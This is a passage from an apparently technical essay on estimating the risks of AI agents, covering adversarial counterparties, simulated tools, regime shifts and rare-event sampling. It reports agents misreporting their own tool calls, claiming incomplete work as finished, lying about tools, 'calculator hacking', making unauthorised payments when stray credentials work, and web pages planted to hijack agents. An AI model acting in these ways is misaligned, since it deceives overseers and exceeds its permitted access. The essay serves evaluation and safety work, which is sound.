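In the third case, the agent meets strangers on the open internet. It may not know whom another agent works for, or whether it is dealing with an agent at all. A good record is weak evidence of honesty, because a fraudster can behave well until a large order arrives. Here Reid and colleagues recommend assuming that any counterparty may be an adversary, however cooperative it seems at first.

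This third situation is still uncommon for companies. In mid-2026, the organisations that Reid and colleagues consulted used agents mostly for internal work or narrow customer-service tasks, and rarely connected agents to each other on purpose. But members of the public have begun using their own agents to deal with companies, so a customer-service agent can interact with strangers' agents even if its owner didn't plan for it.

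Agents can also fail together, which human counterparties do less often. Suppose the purchasing agent places 100 orders a day, each with a 2% chance of a loss. If the sellers' agents fail independently, the company loses an average of two orders a day and almost never more than ten. If all the sellers use the same model, and a flaw in it has a 2% chance of appearing on any given day, the average is still two, but the company loses nothing on most days and all 100 orders on one day in fifty.

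### When to use a probability

These cases suggest that a probability is defensible when the other parties are numerous, act independently and behave in ways that do not depend on the agent's weaknesses. One test of the last condition is whether they would behave differently if the company published a list of those weaknesses. A payment service would break down just as often. Most honest customers would carry on as before, but some would start asking for discounts if they read that the agent never refuses one.

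Adversaries' actions can sometimes be given probabilities. Insurers use past claims to set burglary premiums, even though burglars choose their targets. This works because there are many burglars and houses differ, so no single break-in method works on every house. Copies of an AI agent are much more alike than houses. The red-teaming contest produced families of attacks that often worked across tasks and models, so the discovery of one attack could change the loss rate for many companies at once.

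A worst case is the better choice when the attacker can see whether an attempt worked, try again easily and gain a lot from a success. It also suits losses that the company cannot reverse or survive, since an accurate estimate of the average would not help after such a loss.

Most agents meet both kinds of party, so an evaluator can give probabilities to the ordinary ones and a worst case to the rest. If a is the share of orders on which the agent meets an adversary, the overall risk is

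R(π) = (1 − a) · R_ordinary(π) + a · R_max(π, B)

The cyberattack models of Murray and colleagues similarly separate the number of attackers from the chance that an attack succeeds. For the agent, the evaluator would estimate a from fraud records and R_max from a red team with a stated budget. Suppose the agent loses money on 0.1% of ordinary orders, 2% of orders involve a fraudster (a), and the best known fraud succeeds 30% of the time (R_max). The overall risk of losing money on an order is 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 30%, or about 0.7%. Replacing the 30% with the 2.8% average for fraud would give about 0.15%.

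The least reliable input is a, the share of orders involving fraudsters, because successful fraud attracts more of them. If a rises to 10%, the risk rises to 3.1%. The evaluator should therefore also report the risk at the highest value of a that seems plausible.

The company can also influence *a*. If an attempt costs a fraudster $20 and the best method works 30% of the time, he needs to gain more than about $67 from each success to profit on average. A $60 limit on first orders from unknown sellers would make a single attempt unprofitable on average, unless he finds a method that works more often or costs less.

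## Whether tools can be simulated faithfully

An evaluator can reasonably assign a probability to a payment service's outages because the service, unlike a fraudster, does not look for weak purchasing agents. Its responses are harder to simulate, because each one depends on what the agent has already done. Williams and colleagues point out that one run of a coding agent can involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on or change things outside the conversation, such as files. A mistake in one simulated response can affect everything the agent does afterwards.

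### What a generator must represent

A tool turns a request into a response, and may change its own state in the process. If the tool is in state x and the agent makes request c, the generator needs a rule

P(y, x′ | x, c)

which gives the probability of each response y and new state x′. When the purchasing agent pays $2,000 from an account that holds $10,000, the response is normally a receipt and the new state is a balance of $8,000. Several things can go wrong:

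- The tool is missing, so every request returns an error.
- The agent lacks permission. It may be able to read the balance but not to pay.
- The tool fails for a while, or responds too late to be useful.
- The response is stale and describes an earlier state, such as yesterday's price.
- The response is wrong but looks normal.
- The state changes without the agent finding out. The payment goes through, but the confirmation never arrives.

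A simulator that treats every missing confirmation as a failed payment will miss the double payments that occur when an agent retries a payment that has already gone through. If 1% of payments produce no confirmation and half of those have gone through, an agent that always retries will pay twice on 0.5% of orders, unless the service rejects duplicates.

Some test environments track state in detail. *ARE* (2025) introduced a Meta platform for building simulated environments, and Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, used it to simulate a smartphone with 12 apps and 101 tools. Each app keeps its own records, and each tool either reads or changes them. The clock keeps running while the agent thinks, so an email can arrive or a taxi booking can be cancelled before the agent has decided what to do.

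Other environments limit state on purpose. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes a benchmark that resets all its services before every task so that runs do not affect each other. This makes scores easier to compare, but it excludes problems left over from earlier work, such as a duplicate order the agent placed the day before.

### Failures that happen together

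Suppose the company adds a second payment service as a backup, and each service is down 1% of the time. The purchasing agent makes an irreversible bank transfer only when both are down. If the outages are independent, this happens on 1% × 1% = 0.01% of orders, or 5 of the 50,000 orders the company places in a year. If both services run in the same data centre and always fail together, it happens on 1% of orders, or 500 a year.

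Most real cases probably lie somewhere in between, but even a little overlap matters. Let s be the probability of a shared outage and i the probability that a service fails for its own reasons when there is no shared outage. Then

P(one service down) = s + (1 − s) · i

P(both down) = s + (1 − s) · i²

If each service is down 1% of the time and one outage in ten is shared, shared outages (s) take up 0.1% of the time and each service's independent outages (i) about 0.9%. Both services are then down together 0.108% of the time, which is 11 times the figure if all outages were independent, even though 90% of each service's outages are. An evaluator who has each service's outage log but does not know whether the services share a data centre, a bank or a login system could therefore be wrong by a factor of up to 100.

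Real tool failures also cluster in time. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) describes a test that rejects tool calls at random, with a probability of 10% or 30%, to imitate timeouts and service errors. If the rejections are independent, an agent that tries a call three times at the 10% setting fails 0.1% of the time. If the 10% comes from outages that outlast the agent's retries, it fails 10% of the time. Independent rejections therefore make retrying look more useful than it is in a real outage, when the agent needs to find another way to do the task or stop.

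### What faults do to agents

An evaluator can't learn how an agent copes with broken tools if the tools in the test never break. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested this by adding faults to 24 tasks from an existing benchmark, with simulated tools for uses such as files, share trading and travel booking. Six models made a total of 1,920 runs. In each faulty run, one tool call timed out, failed because the tool was missing or a parameter had been renamed, or returned a plausible but wrong value. Kraishan created the wrong values by changing a number by 20% to 60%, dropping an item from a list or replacing a field.

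Another language model then judged whether the agent had treated the response as a problem. Kraishan also checked whether the run left the environment in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. Agents behave somewhat randomly, so even two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

| Fault | Agent treated the response as a problem | Same final state as a fault-free run |
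|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents usually noticed an error message, but missed about four in ten of the wrong values. They probably did worse, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of the runs where the call had worked. If they raise false alarms at the same rate when a value is wrong, they actually noticed only about 44% of the wrong values.

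Only the missing tool clearly changed the final state. Selection could explain part of this effect, since the fault occurred only if the agent called the missing tool, which it did in 71% of runs. But selection probably explains little of it, because the renamed-parameter fault was triggered in much the same way, in 74% of runs, and had little effect on the final state. The result for wrong values can overstate recovery. An agent that reads a price of $400 instead of $600 and passes it on to its user counts as having recovered, because the environment is still in the correct state.

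Neither reasoning models nor an instruction to check every result helped. Reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but recovered about equally often. Kraishan tested the instruction on one pair of models, which noticed 60.6% of wrong values without it and 59.6% with it. These results do not support choosing a reasoning model because it is expected to be more cautious, though the six models tested are well behind the current frontier and newer ones may do better.

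*AgentCheck* (2026) reports a similar weakness. In its test, five agents received identical faulty responses and scored between 77 and 105 out of 120. All five did worst when the data were stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty. The best agent scored 29 out of 40 on these cases and 76 out of 80 on the rest, while the worst scored 13 and 64. When asked for India's current population, three agents gave the figure from the 2011 census, although the response included the year.

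These results suggest that an evaluator who simulates only outages will miss the faults that agents handle worst. The benchmark with the resetting services includes eleven kinds of silent fault, such as a search that ignores its last filter. A purchasing agent that asked for sellers with good ratings and at least a hundred past sales would also get sellers with fewer sales, with no sign that the search had dropped the second condition.

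Meta's figures are harder to interpret. Froger and colleagues added random tool failures, changes in how tools must be called, and distractions such as spam to 160 scenarios. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, succeeded in 35.4% of these noisy scenarios, compared with an average of 48.2% across the benchmark's five ordinary categories. The success rates of Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also about a quarter lower with noise, while Kimi-K2's was only about a tenth lower. These comparisons are rough because the ordinary scores come from all 800 ordinary scenarios, not just the 160 that received noise.

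One experiment compared how well agents met deadlines when the clock stopped while the model was thinking and when it kept running. The agent had to act no more than 5 seconds before or 25 seconds after a set time. GPT-5 at its highest setting succeeded 34.4% of the time with the clock stopped and never with it running. Claude 4 Sonnet fell from 26.7% to 8.1%. The delay came from the model, not its tools, but a slow tool would use up the same few seconds. A simulator that responds instantly could therefore greatly overstate how well an agent meets deadlines.

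Simulated faults can be useful even when their frequencies are wrong. Kraishan cites an earlier study, PALADIN, in which training on injected errors raised agents' recovery rate from about 24% to 90%. To predict losses, the company would still need to know how often each fault occurs.

### Where the responses come from

The easiest way to produce realistic tool responses is to reuse real ones. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose this for comparing models. Their agent investigates technical incidents. They would give a new model the tool outputs that the old model received, with no access to a live system, and check whether it reached the same diagnosis.

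Replaying recorded tool responses works only while the new model makes the same calls as the old one. If each call has a 99% chance of matching the record, the chance that all 200 calls in a run match is only 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If evaluators keep only the fully matching runs, they will mostly test the new model where it behaves like the old one.

A language model can simulate a tool by writing the response that the tool would plausibly have given. The approach goes back to ToolEmu (Ruan, Dong et al., 2023), which used a language model to emulate tools and look for risky behaviour by agents. The evaluator does not have to build a working version of each tool, and no real files are lost if an agent tries to delete them. But the language model may contradict its earlier responses or make up an account balance that does not match the payments so far.

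OpenAI took up the method because it faced a dilemma. Rebuilding every system that a past coding task relied on is often impractical, and letting an unreleased model loose on the live systems could cause the very harm that the evaluation is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools, and gave it four aids:

1. The original run. If the new model repeats a call, the simulator can return the recorded response, and if the call is similar, it can adapt one. It can also reproduce temporary failures from the original run, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.
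2. A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container. The simulator can run commands there and report what really happens, as long as they need no network or other outside system.
3. A searchable database of tool calls and responses from other conversations, which shows what a given tool's output usually looks like.
4. Read-only access to network services, so that the simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned.

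The original run is less useful to the simulator once the new model takes a different path, which is when the evaluator most needs a simulator. The copy of the code dates from the original task, but a live service may have changed since then, so the simulator could combine, for example, code from March with a database from June.

The team randomly selected about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI staff from those for which it had the complete state of the code. These runs were probably easier to simulate than coding work in general. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, and GPT-5.5 took over for the simulated part. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then received the start of a conversation and two continuations, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulation 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when the simulator had all four. Each aid seemed to help on its own, and the gains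 seemed to add up.

### Why a fooled judge is not enough

A judge that cannot tell the two apart picks the simulation half the time, so 49.5% looks almost perfect. It is certainly a large improvement, and it shows that the simulator no longer makes the obvious mistakes that gave it away before. But it says little about rare events. Suppose the simulator is perfect in most runs and so bad in a fraction d of them that the judge always notices. The judge then picks the simulation in a share

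W = (1 − d) / 2

of comparisons. With d = 1%, W is exactly 49.5%. The published figure is therefore compatible with a simulator that gets one run in a hundred completely wrong.

Under the independent generator, the purchasing agent loses money on 0.1% of orders, when a fraudulent seller and a payment outage coincide. A simulator that always got these orders wrong and handled all others perfectly would still fool the judge 49.95% of the time. The evaluator would need nearly four million comparisons to distinguish this rate reliably from 50%, so the test could miss simulator errors on every order that loses money.

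Errors can also cancel out. If the judge spots the simulation in 40% of pairs, mistakes it for the real one in another 40% because it looks tidier, and guesses in the rest, the result is 50% even though most of the pairs differ visibly. This could have happened in OpenAI's test because the real continuation came from GPT-5.4 and the simulated one from GPT-5.5. The judge was comparing two models as well as two sets of tools, and a preference for the newer model's work could have offset flaws in the simulated tool responses.

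The choice of judge also matters, because the simulator and the judge were both built on GPT-5.4 and may reflect the same assumptions about what a realistic response looks like. Williams and colleagues refined the instructions for both over eight rounds, first improving the simulator and then strengthening the judge. This is better than tuning the simulator against a fixed judge, but a different model or an experienced engineer might still catch flaws that this judge misses.

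A simulator needs to produce the right mix of successes, refusals, delays and errors in the right circumstances. Evaluators can check much of this directly by counting how often each occurs in real and simulated runs. The simulator does not have to reproduce each response exactly. If a purchasing agent behaves the same way with a balance of $8,000 as with one of $8,200, the simulator can return either.

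An even better test is to compare the result the evaluator cares about in simulated and real runs. Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on its own past tasks with simulated tools and found rates of misbehaviour similar to those in the real runs. This is stronger evidence than the judge's verdict, at least for behaviour common enough to count, but it cannot show how the simulator performs when a new model does something GPT-5.4 never tried.

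### Simulated tools in customer service

Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, used simulated tools to choose between versions of a customer-service agent. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator in which the language model that plays the customer also responds to the agent's tool calls. The model receives part of the customer's data and a plan for how the data should change during the conversation. Its responses must fit the real tool's format and agree with one another, so a card's delivery status should not change unless something has happened to the card.

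These responses have no database behind them, and each conversation is separate, so one customer's actions cannot affect another's. A purchasing agent tested this way would never find that someone else had just bought the last printer. Because one model supplies both the customer's story and the bank's records, the two may agree more often than they do in real life.

Alcobaça and colleagues replace tools that hold or change data with simulations, but tools that only look things up may stay live. They acknowledge that they do not test how the bank's own systems behave, including how long they take, what data they retain and what side effects they have. They aim to find differences between agents large enough to affect a decision, and leave smaller ones to live trials.

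The simulator seems useful for that purpose. In one round, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model that was cheap to explore, failed to retrieve information properly in 35.2% of simulated conversations, compared with 2.4% for the model then in use. The team revised the prompt to reduce these failures and tried the new model on real customers. The share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction. The tests also caught failed tool calls and a setup that lacked the software needed to read them.

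The evidence that simulated scores match real ones is weaker. Across four earlier versions of the agent, simulated and real failure scores had a correlation of 0.74, which Alcobaça and colleagues call high. With only four versions, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The simulator correctly identified the best and worst versions, but it scored the worst at 0.556, compared with 0.437 in real use. Bank experts also judged whether 100 conversations were real or simulated, and got 77 right, but they did not see the tool calls, so their judgements did not test whether the tool responses were realistic.

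A live trial is a sensible way to test what the simulator leaves out if a failure would only annoy a customer, but a poor way to find out whether a purchasing agent pays twice when a confirmation goes missing. The company could test that on a working copy of the payment system that uses fake money, keeps accurate balances and can be set to drop confirmations.

### Checking what the agent could really do

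All these methods assume that the evaluator knows which tools the agent has. Suppose the company runs the purchasing agent 1,000 times in an environment that is supposed to block real payments, but an old password still works in 100 of the runs. The agent makes an unauthorised payment in six of those 100, costing the company real money. The company would report an unauthorised payment rate of 0.6%, but the rate is 6% when the agent can pay and zero when it cannot. The 0.6% would be right only for an agent that can pay one time in ten.

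The opposite mistake, a simulation that prevents the failure being tested for, is easier to overlook. Suppose the test account is locked and nobody notices. The agent makes no unauthorised payments in 1,000 runs, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the rate of such payments. That bound doesn't apply to an agent with a working account, because the locked account would have blocked any payment the agent attempted.

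Vispute and Kadam propose a way to check what an agent did. Their system records the permissions someone has granted, such as reading monitoring data for the payments service. It also logs tool calls, shell commands and file changes separately from the agent's own account, in a place the agent can read but not alter. A program then compares the log with the agent's account to find calls the agent left out, invented or misdescribed. In one case, an agent reported that it had searched the Montreal region when its request had gone to Ashburn. The system is still mainly a design, and they have yet to publish full results.

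Even a complete log shows only the access the agent used. If the agent never tries an old password, the log will look the same whether or not the password works. Logs may also miss some of what the agent does. For example, an agent could write a script that contacts an outside server, and the shell log might show only that the agent ran the script.

The evaluator can learn more by attempting forbidden actions from inside the agent's environment before the test begins, such as opening an outside website, logging in with old passwords or sending one cent from the payment account. They should also try the actions the agent is supposed to be able to take, because an agent blocked by a locked account would otherwise appear well behaved. Passwords and network settings change, so a check from last month may no longer hold. A published failure rate should therefore come with a list of what the agent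 could reach during the runs.

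## How regime shifts make a generator out of date

The probabilities in a scenario generator go out of date. For example, a generator built from last year's orders reflects last year's sellers, prices and tools, even if these have since changed.

Some of the changes happen in the outside world, such as a new season, a war or a new law. Others expand what the system does, as when its owner adds a tool or people find a new use for it. People also adapt to the system, as fraudsters do once they learn which tricks work on it. Williams and colleagues add that new privacy rules can alter which conversations an evaluator may replay, so the record can change even when people use the system as before.

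A long enough record shows recurring changes, such as a December rush, but not changes that have never happened before. New laws and changes in reach are also missing. The evaluator can add a new law by hand because its date is usually public, and the company makes many of the changes in reach itself, so it knows when they will happen. Responses appear in the record only after a delay, and those recorded are responses to the old system.

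Google has measured one such response by searching an archive of the public web for instructions planted to hijack AI agents. The number of malicious ones rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. A generator still using November's share of hostile pages in February would therefore have produced about a quarter too few. Most of the attacks were crude, and the archive leaves out the major social media sites. The change would be bigger if attackers adopted the advanced methods that researchers have published, and a count of past attacks would not show this in advance.

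### A regime-switching model

A regime-switching model is a table of transition probabilities. For the purchasing agent, each row could give the chances for next week:

| This week | Normal next week | Shortage next week |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99% | 1% |
| Shortage | 9% | 91% |

The probability of leaving a regime determines how long it lasts on average. A shortage with a 9% chance of ending each week lasts an average of 1/0.09, or about 11 weeks. If a shortage has a 1% chance of starting in any week without one, the share of weeks in shortage over many years is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.09) = 10%, as in the earlier model of the agent.

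An evaluator could get the same 10% of weeks in shortage by drawing each week independently, but shortages would then last only 1.1 weeks on average. The agent loses money on 1.54% of shortage orders, so at 1,000 orders a week an average shortage causes about 170 losses with the table and 17 with independent draws. Although the long-run loss rate is 0.19% in both models, a company that could absorb 17 losses in one shortage might not survive 170.

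Persistence also makes short records misleading. With the table's probabilities, a random 13-week period has an 80% chance of containing no shortage (0.9 × 0.99¹²), compared with 25% if each week were drawn independently. An evaluator who replays the last quarter's orders will therefore usually test the agent without any shortage.

### What a quiet record leaves open

To estimate the chance of entering a shortage, the evaluator divides the number of times a shortage began by the number of normal weeks in which one could have begun. If the record contains no shortages, the estimate is zero, which is too confident.

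The rule of three gives a better answer. After 100 weeks without a shortage, the weekly probability of entering one could still be about 3%. At that rate, the chance of entering one within the next 20 weeks is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%.

The 100 weeks may contain 100,000 orders, but all the orders in a week share one regime, so there are only 100 chances to see a shift. The 1.3 million conversations that Williams and colleagues studied have the same limit, because they span only 33 weeks, with some gaps. An event that never happened in those weeks could still have a 9% chance of happening in any given week.

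This is a serious problem for declared models. The choice between Duffey's two policies depended on whether the chance of a shift was below about 1.27% per step. If each step were a week, it would take 234 weeks without a shift, or four and a half years, to establish with 95% confidence that the chance was below that threshold. The calculation also assumes that the probability stays constant throughout, which is doubtful.

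The average length of a shortage is even harder to estimate. A record with no shortages provides no data on it, and a record with a single 11-week shortage gives a 95% confidence interval from about 3 weeks to more than 8 years. The evaluator would need to consult experts or records from similar markets.

### How much rates move during a deployment

Williams and colleagues found that the median variation in misbehaviour rates while one model was in use was larger than the median change from one model to the next. Above the 75th percentile, the changes between models were larger, so the biggest changes tended to come with a new model. The comparison excludes GPT-5.4, for which they had only two weeks of data.

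This variation suggests that a forecast can be right in a model's first week and wrong by its tenth. Some of it, however, came from changes to the system, because OpenAI updated the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation) and made other adjustments along the way. Replaying more recent conversations would not correct for those changes. Chance probably contributed as well. If graders flag a behaviour twice a week on average, they will find no cases in about one week in seven and four or more in about one week in seven, even if nothing has changed.

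The evidence that use itself changes is clearer. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot from April to September 2024. Over those six months, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of tasks, and text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. If a misbehaviour occurred once in every 1,000 text-generation tasks and nowhere else, its overall rate would have nearly doubled, from 6.1 to 11.6 per 100,000 tasks, with no change in the model.

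Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 individual users and found that they hardly changed their habits. The overall shift came mainly from newcomers, who used the chatbot differently from people who had joined earlier. A generator can therefore become outdated even if no existing user changes their behaviour.

### The WildChat test

The WildChat conversations, which people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, offer a test of how well old data predict newer models' behaviour. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 of them, had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write new final replies, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in each model's real traffic. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent traffic. The WildChat estimates still correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, significantly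 more often than chance.

In a companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) added two older models to the comparison. For each behaviour, they ranked the five models by WildChat rate and by real rate, and the correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.57. The old conversations produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although the behaviour first appeared about 18 months after the last of those conversations.

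The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of age because the two sources also have different users. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat users most resemble the most active Copilot users, who do more programming and writing than most people. Some of the extra error may therefore come from differences between users rather than the age of the conversations. But both error figures also include error from flaws in the simulated environment, which could hide part of the effect of using old conversations.

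These results may mean that ordinary drift does limited damage in chat. Conversations two or three years old still gave rates typically within a factor of three of the real ones, which is close enough to tell common failures from rare ones.

The WildChat test also offers some support for Williams and colleagues' warning that their results are not evidence of robustness to step changes in what a model can do. Sheahan and Carroll identified six behaviours as the most relevant to agentic work, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that is incomplete. WildChat contains little agentic work, and they report that errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. That multiple is hard to reconcile with their mean error of 3.6× across all the misalignment categories, so a few extreme misses may have inflated the multiple. But old chats would plausibly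 predict these behaviours worst, because models have gained many more tools since those chats took place.

Drift changes how often familiar situations occur, while a step change adds situations for which the record has no failure rate. Suppose the purchasing agent loses money on 0.1% of its usual orders. The company then lets it sign contracts, which it does for 5% of orders, and it loses money on 4% of those. The overall loss rate becomes 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 4%, or about 0.3%, three times what a replay of old orders would predict. Reweighting the old orders would not reveal the 4% loss rate, because the agent signed no contracts in any of them.

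Last year's conversations are a reasonable test for a chatbot if people still use it in much the same way, but relying on old data would be reckless for an agent that has just gained access to a bank account.

### Keeping a generator up to date

The simplest remedy is to use only recent data. Williams and colleagues originally drew on long periods to get broad coverage and even out seasonal effects, but now think the most recent traffic might have been better. Their sample from two weeks of GPT-5.4 use contained about 700,000 conversations, so a product as big as ChatGPT loses little precision by using a short window. But the purchasing company places only about 2,000 orders in two weeks. If none goes wrong, the upper bound on the loss rate is 0.15%, compared with 0.006% after a year without losses. A two-week window will also usually contain no shortage.

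A longer window includes more regimes, but also conditions that no longer exist. If the share of fraudulent sellers doubled from 1% to 2% six months ago, a year of records gives an average of 1.5%. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) trained small models on WildChat prompts up to a certain month and compared each one, on prompts from a later month, with a model whose training data extended to that month. On average, the models with older data lost 44% of the comparisons and won 37%, and the losses tended to grow with the time lag. This experiment was about training, not testing, but it suggests that old data loses value gradually. An evaluator could therefore give older weeks less weight instead of discarding them at a fixed age.

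Another option is to report a separate figure for each regime. If s is the share of orders placed during a shortage, the purchasing agent's loss rate is

R = (1 − s) × 0.04% + s × 1.54%

This gives 0.19% when s is 10% and 0.49% when s is 30%. If shortages become more common, the company can recalculate its risk without new tests.

The same method works for groups of users, and the differences between groups may be large. When Seegmiller and Preum trained a model on one group's prompts and tested it on another's, it lost 87% of comparisons with a model trained on the second group and won 2%. Comparing this result with the experiment on data age overstates how much more groups matter than time, because in that experiment the model with newer data could also train on the older months, which made the two models more alike. Still, the result is a good reason not to rely on one average for everyone.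 Hicke and Tomlinson's finding that people keep their habits also suggests that figures for well-chosen groups could stay accurate longer than an overall average.

Separate figures require enough data for each regime, which is hard to get when a regime is rare. In 100 weeks, the company might see one shortage or none. It would then have to simulate a shortage from stated assumptions, and the 1.54% would be only as reliable as those assumptions. Someone also has to recognise which regime the company is in. Prices make a shortage obvious, but a new kind of fraud may go unnoticed for months.

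Re-estimating the generator on a schedule limits how old it can get, but the evaluator has to keep repeating the work, and the generator still leaves out changes that happen between updates. With quarterly updates, a shortage could last up to 13 weeks before the generator included it, and the agent could lose money on about 200 orders in that time. The company could avoid most of this delay by monitoring prices and updating the generator early when they jump.

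Monitoring is less effective for gradual changes. If the loss rate in normal weeks doubled, the company would expect about 10 losses in a quarter instead of 5. The old rate would produce 10 or more losses about 4% of the time, so even three months of data would be only moderate evidence of a change.

Frequent updates also make it harder to check past forecasts. OpenAI, for example, could not fairly test its GPT-5.5 predictions because its simulation pipeline had changed. Evaluators can reduce this problem by keeping a frozen copy of each generator and scoring its forecasts alongside those of the new version. When the company plans to give the agent a new tool or permission, evaluators should test the change with written scenarios beforehand rather than wait for a scheduled update.

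## Estimating rare events when the distribution is known

Even a generator with the right probabilities can be too slow to sample from. If an evaluator estimates a small probability p by counting failures in N independent runs, the typical error, as a share of p, is

relative error ≈ 1 / √(pN)

Reducing the error to 10% therefore takes 100/p runs, enough to see about 100 failures. For a loss that happens once in a million orders, this means 100 million runs. At one cent per run, the estimate would cost $1 million, and a long run with many tool calls costs far more than a cent.

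Showing only that a failure is rarer than some limit p takes fewer runs than estimating its rate, because the rule of three requires just 3/p runs without a failure. Even that can be impractical. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a research institute, calculated that a self-driving car would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than that of American drivers. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need more than twelve years to drive that far.

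Replaying conversations can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of one million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing. They suggest that future versions could oversample conversations likely to lead to failures and then correct for the oversampling.

### Sampling the dangerous cases more often

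Importance sampling is the standard way to make this correction. The evaluator draws worlds from a stress distribution Q instead of the base distribution P, and gives each run the weight

w(ω) = P(ω) / Q(ω)

The estimate adds up the weights of the runs that failed and divides by the number of runs:

p̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ w(ωᵢ) · 1{τᵢ violates C}

If a world is ten times as likely under Q as under P, a failure in that world counts a tenth as much. Q must give some probability to every world that can occur under P and in which the system can fail, or the estimate will leave those failures out.

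Suppose the company has told its purchasing agent to wait during payment outages, but the agent sometimes pays by bank transfer anyway. Under the independent generator, 2% of sellers are fraudulent and the payment service is down for 5% of orders. The evaluator runs 250 orders for each of the four combinations of seller (honest or fraudulent) and payment service (up or down), instead of drawing orders at random. This is a stratified sample, which fixes how many runs each group gets. Each group's weight is its share of real orders divided by its 25% share of the test.

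| Seller and payment service | Share of real orders | Weight | Losses in 250 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, working | 93.1% | 3.724 | 0 |
| Honest, down | 4.9% | 0.196 | 0 |
| Fraudulent, working | 1.9% | 0.076 | 0 |
| Fraudulent, down | 0.1% | 0.004 | 50 |

The estimated loss rate is 50 × 0.004 / 1,000 = 0.02%, with a typical error of about 13% of that estimate. Plain sampling would need over 300,000 runs to be as precise.

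That precision applies only to the losses the evaluator expected. Suppose the agent also loses money on one in a thousand ordinary orders, perhaps by misreading a price. These losses would be almost five times as common as the ones in the table, but 250 ordinary runs would miss them 78% of the time. If one appeared, its weight of 3.724 would raise the estimate from 0.02% to 0.39%. Importance sampling gives the right answer on average, but here most estimates would be far too low and a few far too high. An evaluator who concentrates on dangerous cases should therefore still run plenty of ordinary ones.

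### Asking the same question 10,000 times

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request a thousand times and then comply. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters for five small open models, using 313 harmful requests with no jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's safeguards).

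When Llama-3.1-8B gave a single answer to each request, always choosing its most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, it answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five models, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples per request, but less safe after about 1,000.

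Another model judged which answers were harmful. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to have failed on 63% of requests, because each request had 10,000 answers. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that the judge is more accurate than this, at least on Olmo's answers. Importance sampling would not remove the problem, because it estimates how often the judge flags an answer, rightly or wrongly.

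To avoid generating 10,000 answers per request, Angell and colleagues sampled from an altered model that complied more readily. They weighted each answer x to a request c by

w(x) = p(x | c) / q(x | c)

where p is its probability under the original model and q its probability under the altered one. The results matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 plain samples would usually contain no harmful answer at all.

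This comparison left out requests for which 10,000 plain samples had produced nothing harmful, so it does not test the method on much rarer harmful answers. For example, Angell and colleagues estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes with a probability of 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, which is too small to confirm with 10,000 samples.

They also found that small changes in wording could matter more than any error in the estimate. They had another model rewrite each request in 25 ways, without trying to defeat the safeguards. The worst rewrite of the question about xenophobia raised the estimated probability to 28%, about two million times the original. An evaluator who wants to predict harm in deployment therefore needs a distribution over requests as well as an accurate estimate for each one.

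### Why long runs make the weights unstable

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling for much rarer outputs, with probabilities as low as one in a billion. They tested it on more than 300 events in two small models and had an independent estimate of each event's probability for comparison. For one family of events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even when the training of the altered model is counted.

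It was still imprecise. With 128 samples per estimate, the error at the 95th percentile averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 16) for events with a probability below 10⁻⁷. With such an estimate, an evaluator could tell a one-in-100-million failure from a one-in-10,000 failure, but not from a one-in-30-million failure.

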